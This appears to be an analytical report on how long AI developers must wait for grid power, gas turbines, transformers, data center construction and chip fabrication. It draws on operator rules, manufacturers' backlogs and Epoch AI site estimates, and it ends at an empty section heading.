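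PJM has proposed services that would let large loads connect sooner if they can reduce their demand within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure to do so would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. Without another source of power, a suspended site could lose a third of a year's computing, compared with the half a percent it had agreed to give up. AI developers will probably want batteries or on-site generation before they accept such terms.

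SPP has gone furthest with rules of this kind. It has one study process for large loads and another for power plants built near them. Its Conditional High Impact Large Load Service gives a data center interruptible power for up to seven years while the utility completes the upgrades. Seven years is the longest wait that Majkut and colleagues report, so the service could in principle cover the whole delay. SPP has also proposed a service for sites that need no upgrades, but it would cut off their power whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour. Holland & Knight notes that this is well below the triggers other grid operators have proposed. An AI developer with billions of dollars of chips probably would not accept those terms, though cryptocurrency miners might.

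Texas offers similar options. A developer can let ERCOT reduce the site's power use when local lines are full, or build its own generation and ask for a smaller connection. Once ERCOT resumes its approvals, some of the sites waiting in Batch Zero could therefore receive part of their power before all the transmission work is finished.

The federal government has been trying to spread such rules since October 23, 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to start a rulemaking on large loads. On June 18, 2026, instead of writing a single national rule, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. The six, which do not include ERCOT, serve nearly two-thirds of US demand. The orders covered faster studies, flexible service, protection of other customers from the costs, and the treatment of power plants built near large loads. *Federal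 Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. Majkut and colleagues checked each operator's existing rules against FERC's five criteria and found that they plausibly met the criterion in only 6 of 30 cases, with SPP doing best.

By December 1, all six operators had filed proposals, and FERC still had to rule on them. PJM's proposal is the most ambitious. PJM wants to study power plants and large loads together, cut the study time from two years to one, and impose financial requirements earlier to discourage speculative applications (PJM 2026). The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, had warned in October that combining the studies could lengthen delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*.

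Even if the plan works, it will not help a developer that needs power soon. PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The study for an application made then would finish in late 2028. A developer that could start a two-year study in December 2026 would finish at about the same time. For later applicants, the plan would cut the wait only from seven years to six at a site that needs two years of studies and five years of works. PJM's flexible services could help sooner, because PJM has asked FERC to let them take effect on March 16, 2027.

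## How to estimate the wait for power plants and transformers

A developer that can't get enough power from the grid can generate its own, usually by burning natural gas. Utilities that want to serve more data centers often build gas plants too. Both need gas turbines, and three companies make most of the large ones: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan.

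### Why a large turbine takes years

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to boil water for a second, steam-driven turbine. This raises the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity from about 40% to about 60%. The largest gas turbines each produce 400 megawatts or more, most of what a 500-megawatt data center needs.

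The gas that reaches a gas turbine's first blades is hotter than the melting point of their metal. The blades survive because foundries cast them from nickel alloys with narrow channels for cooling air and coat them with ceramic. Few foundries can do this, and they also supply jet engine makers. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, warns that adding casting and coating suppliers too quickly could reduce the quality and life of the parts. He also lists shortages of factory space, assembly capacity and skilled workers. Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power similarly said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that the bottleneck was the capacity of the whole supply chain, so a maker that speeds up only its final assembly will not ship many more turbines.

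Turbine makers also have reason to expand cautiously, because demand boomed in the dot-com era and then collapsed, leaving factories with too little work. GE Vernova is now expanding mostly inside its existing plants. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that the company had installed about 325 new machines in them by the middle of the year and expected to reach about 400 by December. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity for large turbines between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030, but its chief financial officer said this did not mean it would immediately seek twice as many orders.

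Noble thinks today's demand is more durable than demand during the dot-com boom because it comes from many kinds of customer. I would still assume output follows the makers' published plans for the next few years. A developer with enough money could pay for a larger expansion in advance, but the foundries would have to expand too.

### The order books

The table shows how much each maker had sold by mid-2026. Most of the figures come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). The breakdown of GE Vernova's total comes from Turbomachinery Magazine. A reserved slot is a place in the production schedule that a customer pays to hold and can later convert into a firm order.

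| Maker | Firm orders | Reserved slots | Output | Delivery of a new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 63 GW | 20 GW a year from late 2026 | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | perhaps 20–30 GW | 15–16 GW in 2026 | in about three years |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | unknown | to double from 2024 to 2030 | 2031–2034 |

Siemens Energy had more firm orders than GE Vernova, although its backlog of 69 GW looks much smaller than the 116 GW that GE Vernova usually reports. The GE Vernova figure is the sum of its first two columns, while the Siemens Energy figure appears to cover firm orders only. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) puts the company's order backlog at about 60 GW at the end of March. Siemens Energy then booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW, which leaves 69 GW. It expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to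 100 GW by the end of September.

The backlogs kept growing in the autumn. GE Vernova's total reached 122 GW by the end of September, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). In December, its chief executive, Scott Strazik, forecast more than 130 GW by the end of 2026 and at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, with firm orders making up about 90 GW of the 2027 total (Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*).

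Siemens Energy's gas division took €32.8 billion of orders in the year to September, up 45.9% (*Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*, 2026). That figure includes servicing and reflects higher prices, so it can't be converted into gigawatts. Later figures may appear under the name Omterra, which the company will start adopting in January. The head of Mitsubishi's US business said in September that slots for 2029 and 2030 were tight and that contract prices had risen by about 20% in a year (ITHome, *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高*, 2026).

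### Calculating a clearing date

The clearing date is when a maker would finish everything it has already sold. If GE Vernova ships 20 GW a year, the earlier formula, backlog divided by throughput, gives 5.8 years, which puts the clearing date in spring 2032. But GE Vernova (2026) plans to raise its output from an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026 to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, so we need to calculate the date year by year. A straight line between these figures gives 22 GW for 2027 and 27 GW for 2029.

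| Period | Output (GW) | Total since June 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 22 | 32 |
| 2028 | 24 | 56 |
| 2029 | 27 | 83 |
| 2030 | 30 | 113 |

That leaves 3 GW of the 116 GW for 2031. At 30 GW a year, GE Vernova would finish it in about five weeks, clearing the backlog in early February 2031.

The result agrees fairly well with the delivery dates GE Vernova gives its customers. The company was quoting 2031, and Strazik said in the summer that it was "more than halfway" to being contracted for that year. If that means it had sold at least 15 GW of its 2031 output, the next open slot was in the second half of 2031, about five months later than the calculation suggests. The company may expect output to grow more slowly than the straight line assumed here. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year.

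The same method shows how much later delivery would be if a buyer delayed ordering. If GE Vernova has 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026, its backlog would clear in late November 2031, more than nine months later than the date estimated half a year earlier. If it has 150 GW under contract at the end of 2027, the backlog would clear in April 2033.

These are delivery dates, and the turbines still have to be installed and tested. Crews can prepare the site while they wait, but a combined-cycle plant could easily need another year after its turbines arrive.

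### When the clearing date is wrong

The calculation assumes that nobody cancels, that manufacturers serve customers in order and that they meet their production targets. The first assumption is weakest for reservations. If every customer with a reserved slot gave it up, GE Vernova would have only 53 GW to build and would finish in November 2028. That is unlikely, since GE Vernova converted 10 GW of reservations into orders in the second quarter. If 10% of the whole backlog disappeared, GE Vernova would clear the rest about five months earlier than estimated, in September 2030.

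The Japanese company SoftBank ordered equipment from GE Vernova for a site in Ohio with just under 8 GW of demand, about four times the power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. In November, SoftBank alarmed investors when it took a $3.7 billion charge after revising its purchasing plans for data center projects, including the one in Ohio. GE Vernova had by then collected more than half of the contract's value in cash, so cancelling the order completely would be expensive for SoftBank.

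If SoftBank did cancel, GE Vernova would have 8 GW less to deliver, but would clear its backlog only about three months sooner. A developer that took over SoftBank's delivery slots would gain more. Deliveries for Ohio are due to accelerate in 2028 and 2029, so it could get turbines two or three years earlier than with a new order. AI developers can make such deals, since Anthropic has already taken over another firm's generator orders.

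Developers can also pay for speed. Siemens Energy told investors that customers were willing to pay a premium for faster delivery, especially for data centers. Noble reports that average turbine prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. For one gigawatt, the increase is $1 billion, which adds around 3% to the cost of a $30 billion data center. A utility building only the power plant would pay 50% more for equipment.

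AI developers could outbid many other customers for turbines. Siemens Energy expects the world market to reach 110 to 120 GW a year and puts demand from outside data centers at 70 to 80 GW. That leaves roughly 30 to 50 GW, or about a third of the market, for data centers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said many other buyers had already postponed their decisions because so much capacity was going to data centers and the United States. A rich developer's wait may therefore be years shorter than the clearing date suggests, although outbidding others does not increase the total number of turbines.

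The formula can overstate the wait even for buyers who pay no premium. Siemens Energy's 69 GW of orders divided by 15.5 GW a year gives about four and a half years, but the company quotes about three. Part of the difference is that it is expanding its factories. Some customers also order turbines for plants that won't be ready until the 2030s, which leaves earlier slots open. In June, the company was "booked out" until fiscal 2028, and slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

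Smaller turbine makers may have spare capacity when the big three don't. In October 2025, Doosan Enerbility of South Korea sold two 380-megawatt turbines to an American technology company, reportedly xAI, for delivery by the end of 2026, a wait of little more than a year. Two turbines are a small part of the world market, but they could power a data center with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

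To estimate how fast the whole industry can add gas power, I would use the makers' planned output. For one developer, I would use the earliest slot it could buy from anyone, which is probably two to three years away for a company willing to pay. A utility or a poorer developer should expect a wait closer to Noble's figure of more than five years.

### Transformers

Even when power plants are available, a data center may have to wait for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Raising the voltage tenfold lets a power line carry the same power with a tenth of the current. This cuts the energy lost as heat to a hundredth, because the loss is proportional to the square of the current. A transformer at the power plant therefore raises the voltage for transmission, and others near the data center lower it.

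A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, and that field produces a voltage in the second coil. The ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the turns. To reduce 345,000 volts to 34,500, the first coil needs ten times as many turns as the second.

A transformer's core is made of electrical steel, which mills roll into thin sheets so that most of its crystals point in the direction of the magnetic field. Ordinary steel would waste far more energy as heat. Electrical steel is hard to make, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer of the grade that large transformers use. A transformer factory that adds workers and floor space still won't keep up with orders if it can't get enough of this steel.

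Makers build large transformers to order because each site needs its own combination of voltages, power rating and safety limits. Workers wind the coils largely by hand, dry the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test the finished unit, which can weigh several hundred tons. Makers also need parts from specialists such as Trench Group, which makes the insulated bushings that carry current through a transformer's tank. In October, GE Vernova agreed to buy Trench for $9 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B* (2026), Trench supplies more than 800 utilities and large cloud companies. The purchase does not itself add production, but it may give GE Vernova a more secure supply than its rivals.

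Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025 found an average lead time of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks (about two and three-quarter years) for the transformers that raise the voltage at power plants. The survey measured the time from order to delivery in the US market, so installation takes additional time.

Those averages are about a year and a half old, so the wait may have changed. Noble says transformers face long lead times but gives no figure. Without a quote for a particular transformer, I would still start from two and a half to three years.

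Suppose a developer orders equipment in December 2026 for a gas plant that will feed the high-voltage grid. A transformer with a lead time of 144 weeks arrives in September 2029. If the turbines arrive in late 2031, the transformer does not delay the plant. If the developer finds turbines that arrive in December 2028, they sit idle for nine months until the transformer arrives. A shorter wait for generators therefore saves less time if the developer ordered the transformer at the same time.

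The developer can avoid part of this problem by putting small generators next to the data center. Many of them produce power at about 13,800 volts, which the site can distribute without raising it to the voltage of a long-distance line. The data center still needs smaller transformers, but more factories make those.

### Smaller turbines and aircraft engines

According to Noble, smaller gas turbines take 18 to 36 months to arrive. Some of these are aeroderivatives, which makers adapt from aircraft engines. A typical unit produces 30 to 50 megawatts and comes in sections that fit on trucks. Other companies rebuild engines from retired airliners to generate power. A developer that orders early enough could have a data center running on such units in about 24 months.

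Crusoe, the company that built the Stargate campus in Abilene, had ordered 29 aeroderivative gas turbines from GE Vernova by mid-2025, with a total capacity of nearly 1,000 megawatts. A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines to cover repairs and breakdowns, so these 29 would support an off-grid data center of perhaps 850 megawatts. A 500-megawatt site with 35-megawatt turbines needs 15 to carry the load, and its developer might buy 18 to have three spares.

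xAI found an even faster route at its first site in Memphis, where it rented small turbines on trailers. Rental companies already own their machines, so the wait can be a few months or less. But their fleets are small, and once a developer has rented most of them, its rivals have to wait for new ones.

Small turbines at 38% efficiency burn about 58% more gas than a combined-cycle plant at 60% to produce the same electricity. For a data center that draws 1 GW all year, the extra gas would cost about $115 million a year at $4 per million British thermal units. That is less than half a percent of what the data center cost to build, which helps explain why Siemens Energy's customers currently care more about speed than efficiency. Burning the extra gas would also raise carbon dioxide emissions from about 2.6 million to 4.2 million tonnes a year.

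Local pollution can affect the schedule more. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, unless the operator installs equipment to remove them. xAI ran turbines in Memphis before it had an air permit for them, and residents and environmental groups fought the project. In November, Bruch questioned whether some installations made sense if they caused noise and pollution (dpa's *4,1 Milliarden* (2026)). His company sells large turbines that compete with such installations, but regulators may come to share his view. A site that burns this much gas also needs a pipeline that can deliver about 210 million cubic feet a day.

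The wait for small machines is getting longer as more developers choose them. The chairman of Japan's Kawasaki Heavy Industries said its orders for small and medium turbines extended about five years ahead. That is as long as the wait for many large turbines.

### Engines, fuel cells, solar power and reactors

Piston engines work like truck engines but can be as large as a house. They turn 42 to 50% of the fuel's energy into electricity, more than most small turbines do. A large data center might need a hundred of them, and each needs regular maintenance. They emit nitrogen oxides and some unburned methane.

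Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They are quiet, emit very little local pollution and are 50 to 60% efficient. Bloom Energy, the main supplier to data centers, has offered to deliver 50 MW within about three months. But the company planned to be able to make only 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. Operators also have to replace the cells every few years.

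Solar panels with batteries avoid both turbines and pipelines. Newkirk and colleagues found that they were the cheapest choice in most US locations once the cost of waiting was included. But they need a lot of equipment. A panel in a sunny place produces about a quarter of its rated power on average, so a steady 1 GW requires at least 4 GW of panels, or about 5 GW after losses. Storing enough for 16 hours takes 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries. The panels and batteries might cost about $9 billion and cover around 100 square kilometers. Several cloudy days would empty the batteries, so developers would want backup gas generators at most sites.

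Restarting closed reactors is the only comparably fast way to add nuclear power. American companies have planned three restarts: Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they would provide about 2.3 GW, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The last two new reactors in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about a decade to build. Smaller designs may be quicker to build, but they are unlikely to add much power before the early 2030s.

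### How much each source could supply

A power source can have a short wait but add little power, because its makers produce so few units. The table compares the options for a US site. All entries are rough estimates except the waits and prices for gas turbines.

| Source | Wait | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Efficiency | Supply per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 3–5 years or more | 400 MW | $2,000–3,000 | 60% in combined cycle | 40 GW |
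| Small turbines and aircraft engines | 18–36 months | 5–50 MW | $1,500–3,000 | 33–41% | 15 GW |
| Piston engines | 1.5–3 years | 2–20 MW | $1,500–2,500 | 42–50% | 5 GW |
| Fuel cells | under a year | under 1 MW | $3,000–5,000 | 50–60% | 2 GW |
| Solar with batteries | about 2 years | any | $9,000 per steady kilowatt | no fuel | 3 GW |
| Restarted reactors | 2–4 years | 600–840 MW | about $2,000 | no gas | 2.3 GW in total |
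| New reactors | about 10 years | 80–1,100 MW | over $10,000 | no gas | almost none before 2030 |

The 40 GW for large turbines is the combined output of GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. Mitsubishi's part, about 7 GW, is its backlog divided by a five-year wait. Some of the combined output comes from smaller machines, so the first two rows overlap.

Noble's figures can be used to estimate the second row. Customers worldwide ordered 846 gas turbines in 2025, totaling 100.3 GW, and 70% of the machines were below 100 MW. If those roughly 590 turbines averaged 25 MW, they came to about 15 GW, though makers may deliver less than customers ordered. GE Vernova's sales point to a similar scale. It sold 61 aeroderivatives in the second quarter of 2026, or about 8.5 GW a year if they averaged 35 MW and the pace continued.

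Batteries set the limit for solar power. The United States has recently installed around 50 gigawatt-hours of them a year, enough to support about 3 GW of steady load with 16 hours of storage. China makes many times that amount, so developers could raise this figure faster than any other in the table if trade rules let them import more.

Small turbines, piston engines, fuel cells and solar power add up to about 25 GW a year. Factories, oil companies and utilities also want them. If AI data centers got half and kept a fifth of that as spare capacity, the rest could power about 10 GW of new data centers each year. At the power per H100 that Newkirk and colleagues use, this is enough for 7.6 million H100s, almost half of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

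If developer A wants an extra 1 GW as soon as possible, it needs a tenth of the 10 GW that manufacturers can supply in a year. It can probably have the power in about two years, or sooner if it rents. If A wants 10 GW, it has to outbid nearly every other data center owner. If all the developers together order 30 GW in one year, the last buyer waits about two years longer than the first, and both also have to wait for their machines to be made.

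## How to estimate construction time for a data center

Contractors can put up the buildings while the developer waits for turbines, transformers or a grid connection. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas each went from bare land to the first running chips in about 16 months. xAI took a little over four months at its first site in Memphis, where it moved into an empty factory. These times are too short to use as estimates for a developer that starts with neither power nor a building.

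### From bare land to running chips

Contractors clear and level the land, pour foundations, raise a steel frame and add a roof. They install a substation, backup generators and cooling equipment around this shell, and lay power cables and coolant pipes inside it. Technicians then install the racks and connect each one to power, coolant and the fiber-optic network that lets thousands of chips work on one training run. Before handing over the building, engineers run the electrical and cooling systems at full load and look for faulty chips and cables.

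Much of this work overlaps. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, before contractors had finished the first building, and the building was fully running about three months later. A satellite image from that September shows the second building still under construction, chillers being installed beside the third, and a finished roof on the fourth.

### Dating the work from above

Epoch AI estimates when construction starts on each campus, when any part of the campus first operates, and when facility power reaches 1 GW. Land clearing is the easiest to date, because low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days, weather permitting. First operation is harder to date, because satellite images don't show the racks. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. It checks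 these dates against permits, company statements and sometimes drone images.

Epoch AI estimates how much power a building can use by counting the cooling units outside and measuring their fans. Its *Methodology* gives the example of a Google building in Omaha, where analysts calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But when they mistook one type of cooler for another at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

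For sites that have at some point been the largest, Epoch AI expects its dates to be within three months of the actual dates 80% of the time, and its compute estimates within a factor of 1.3. For other sites, the margins are six months and a factor of 1.5. Errors of this size do occur. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings at Abilene as operational, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Oracle then posted that only 0.2 GW was running, and Stewart and Cottier give 0.3 GW in a later version of the report.

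The 150-day assumption also looks short for recent buildings. Amazon finished the roof of Building 11 in Indiana by May 2025, but Epoch AI dates the start of operation to December, more than seven months later. Building 4 at Abilene had a roof by late September 2025 and probably started running the following May, about eight months later.

The difference matters for a site such as Stargate's second Texas campus, in Shackelford County. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, contractors began clearing land in August 2025 and were roofing the first building in mid-April 2026. If they finished the roof in mid-May, the 150-day rule puts first operation in mid-October, while allowing seven or eight months puts it between mid-December and mid-January. The later dates are more plausible, since the builder promised only to hand over the building in late 2026, and the tenant must then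 get it fully running.

### Three sites and what they started with

xAI built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, and has 100,000 H100-equivalents running by September 2, or 131 days later. xAI itself counts 122 days and says that it had been told to expect 24 months, in a statement quoted by the investment firm BOND in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Either way, the count leaves out the years when someone else put up the factory.

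The power supply was less ready than the building. According to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, the factory stands beside a 1.1 GW gas-fired plant, but a site can't draw on a nearby plant without substations and permission to connect. xAI started with rented turbines, and contractors were still connecting the second substation in March 2025. The third looked complete that September, but satellite images first show it connected to the building in February 2026.

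By July 2025, xAI had expanded the site to 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that capacity then fell by about a quarter for two months while xAI replaced its chillers with cooling towers. The four-month figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a determined company needs to fill an existing building with about 140 megawatts of equipment, but not of how long it takes to build a gigawatt of capacity.

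At Abilene, a substation was in place before construction of the data center began. The energy company Lancium found the land and supplied the power infrastructure, and Crusoe built the data center (Robb, 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, two years before land clearing began on May 31, 2024. That summer, Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt gas plant, and Texas approved it within six days.

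Building 1 was fully running around September 26, 2025, almost 16 months after clearing began. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a report by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, gives 12 months for the same building, counting from when the walls began to go up. Applying that figure to an uncleared site would predict completion about four months too early. Counting from the substation would give about three years.

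Building 2 followed in December, and Buildings 3 and 4 probably followed in May 2026. On September 10, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Oracle gave no date for the last two, but Epoch AI estimates that they started around November 1, which would bring the total to 29 months. Because the campus opened in stages, OpenAI waited about 24 months for the average building.

Crusoe did not build faster with practice. It started Buildings 3 and 4 in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but Cleanview cites a Crusoe press release indicating that they were not yet online in June 2026, after the date Epoch AI had estimated. Cleanview also cites reporting by The Information that faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

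Amazon began clearing land at New Carlisle, Indiana, on February 9, 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the first seven buildings were running by June 23, 2025, about 16 months later. Amazon opened seven buildings in the time Crusoe took to open one, so Anthropic started with 398 megawatts of IT power, nearly four times what OpenAI started with. In October, Amazon's cloud chief confirmed that about 500,000 chips were running there.

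Amazon's New Carlisle data center runs on grid power, according to Cleanview. Since a new grid connection can take years, Amazon probably either secured one well before clearing the land or chose a site where the grid had spare capacity. The dates for the later buildings are less certain than Abilene's because Amazon's design has no large outdoor cooling units for analysts to measure. Epoch AI first expected Buildings 17 and 18 to start operating in June 2026, then moved its estimate to October.

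### How long a gigawatt takes

*Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years. These build times were all forecasts, because none of the sites tracked had yet reached 1 GW. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026.

The table compares those forecasts with later estimates. Most of the later ones are for IT power, so the comparison uses Epoch AI's usual ratios of facility power to IT power (1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for xAI). For Abilene, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 megawatts of facility power per building.

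| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Estimated date | Time since construction began |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | April–June 2026 | 13–16 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | not by late November | |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | not by late November | |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | about November 2026 | 29 months |

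All five appear to have missed their dates. The remaining wait was typically about one and a half times as long as forecast, and at least twice as long at Meta's and Microsoft's sites. Some of these gaps are within Epoch AI's margins of error, and it had described the Microsoft site as a borderline case from the start. But if measurement error were the only cause, some sites should have looked early.

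Only Colossus 2 clearly took less than two years. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI started clearing land beside an existing building on February 28, 2025, and had 239 megawatts of IT power by October 19. xAI built much faster than other developers, but more slowly than the research firm SemiAnalysis had thought possible. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported the firm's forecast that the site could reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 megawatts. Going from 239 to 946 megawatts took about eight months.

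Cleanview concludes from New Carlisle and Abilene that grid power delivered the first gigawatt site, while on-site generation was slower and more expensive. It reports that Crusoe spends $19.2 billion per gigawatt on buildings and gas plants, compared with $9 to $11 billion for a typical building, excluding chips. But Colossus 2 relied on gas turbines and took much less time to build, so on-site power isn't always slow. Trackers also disagree about which site reached a gigawatt first. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth.

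Whole campuses take longer. Five other Stargate sites, each planned for 1.2 to 2.2 GW, started construction between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI projected in April that all would be complete in the last quarter of 2028, roughly three years after they started. If the remaining work takes one and a half times as long as projected, they will finish in early 2030, although long schedules may contain more slack than short ones.

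### How fast the largest site is growing

Since August 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. The record sites therefore got about 40% more compute from each megawatt every year.

Most of the difference comes from newer chips. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power when it opened. Colossus 2 had about 1,180 in June 2026, an improvement of roughly 32% a year. The Google site that held both records in August 2024 had about 340, which makes the later growth in compute look steeper.

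The growth rate for compute is estimated from only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within their likely margins of error, the doubling time ranged from about five to ten months.

In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has since grown from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June to almost 1.5 million by late November. Epoch AI expected the next big jumps at QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with 3.5 million in November 2027, and at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, with 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a return to the trend, but the trend would give about 5 million by then.

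A developer can keep growing during a pause at its largest site. OpenAI, for instance, uses Microsoft's sites as well as Abilene and can add compute at several of them at once. A pause matters most to a developer that wants to run its largest training job in one place.

### Delays and cancellations

Far less data center capacity opens than developers announce. SynMax, a satellite data company, says nearly 600 projects totaling over 30 GW were once scheduled to come online in 2026. It now considers about 200 projects totaling 10 GW likely to do so. Archdesk, a construction software company, cites a count by the research firm Sightline Climate in which only about 5 GW of the 16 GW due in 2026 was under construction. About a third of the capacity was likely to open in the first count, and about a third was under construction in the second.

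These counts are of little use for estimating delays at sites where work is well advanced. The evidence above suggests that such sites are usually finished several months late, and that a project that hasn't broken ground is unlikely to provide any compute within 16 months unless it already has a building. A developer that decides in December 2026 to build on bare land is therefore unlikely to have chips running there before about April 2028, even if it has the power.

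Some sceptics also doubt that all the capacity counted as finished exists. The International Energy Agency (IEA) made its own count from satellite images. It found 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity had grown from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with about 20 GW of facility power. The totals are close enough that a large overcount of buildings is unlikely. But satellite images can't show how many chips are running inside, and both counts could be wrong about that in the same way. Statements such as Oracle's on Abilene are better evidence of running chips, though they come from companies that want to appear on schedule.

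Labor is another constraint. Thousands of people worked around the clock at Abilene, and a developer that wants to build several campuses of that size at once has to find a crew that large for each.

Permits and local opposition cause less predictable delays. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, the Stargate site near the Mexican border, where the developers plan to install 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Cleanview thinks the dispute could delay the project by years if environmental groups also persuade federal regulators to slow the permits. As of November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still projected completion in 2028. Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges* reports the IEA's finding that many data center projects with on-site gas power were still at an early stage, so more of these disputes are likely.

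Opponents have the most influence before construction starts. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, set aside an Amazon proposal because of unanswered questions. Lordstown, also in Ohio, banned future data centers, but work had already begun on a small Stargate site there. Opponents can also threaten a finished site. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over xAI's turbines in Mississippi and asked for an emergency order to shut them down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, according to Cleanview.

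A cancellation by one developer can also benefit a rival. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the expansion in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. This would hardly have changed a forecast of total capacity, but a forecast that had already counted those 900 MW as OpenAI's would have overstated OpenAI's lead.

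## How to estimate how fast the supply of AI chips can grow

Fabs, packaging plants and memory makers determine how many AI chips the world gets each year, and they usually need well over a year to add capacity. But one developer can get more chips within months by outbidding its rivals for chips that factories were already going to make. The time it takes to build a fab therefore limits the world's total much more than it limits any one buyer.

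### From permits to finished chips

Before building a fab, a chipmaker designs it and applies for permits. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* reports that permits for a large US fab can take 12 to 18 months, and that state and local agencies issue most of them. Federal reviews could have taken longer, because a full environmental impact statement took 4.5 years on average. An October 2024 law exempts fabs funded by the CHIPS Act, the main US subsidy program for chipmaking, from federal environmental review (MacGillivray, *When Green and Growth Compete*).

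Contractors then put up the shell and build a cleanroom inside it, where filters keep dust off the wafers. A large cleanroom covers 40,000 square meters and holds 2,000 machines, according to Semiconductor Digest. Each machine needs about 50 connections to power, water, gases and other supplies, so the cleanroom needs roughly 100,000 in all. The building accounts for only $4 billion to $6 billion of the fab's total cost of more than $20 billion.

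The chipmaker installs the machines and starts trial production. At first, many of the chips on each wafer don't work. Engineers may spend months raising the yield, which is the proportion of chips that work. A fab that improves its yield from 50% to 80% gets 60% more good chips from the same number of wafers, so the date of first production is a poor guide to when a fab will deliver in quantity.

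Even in a fab that runs smoothly, a wafer of advanced chips typically takes three to four months to go through more than a thousand steps. Packaging and testing take perhaps another month or two, so a wafer that enters the fab in December yields usable processors between April and June.

### What "time to build a fab" covers

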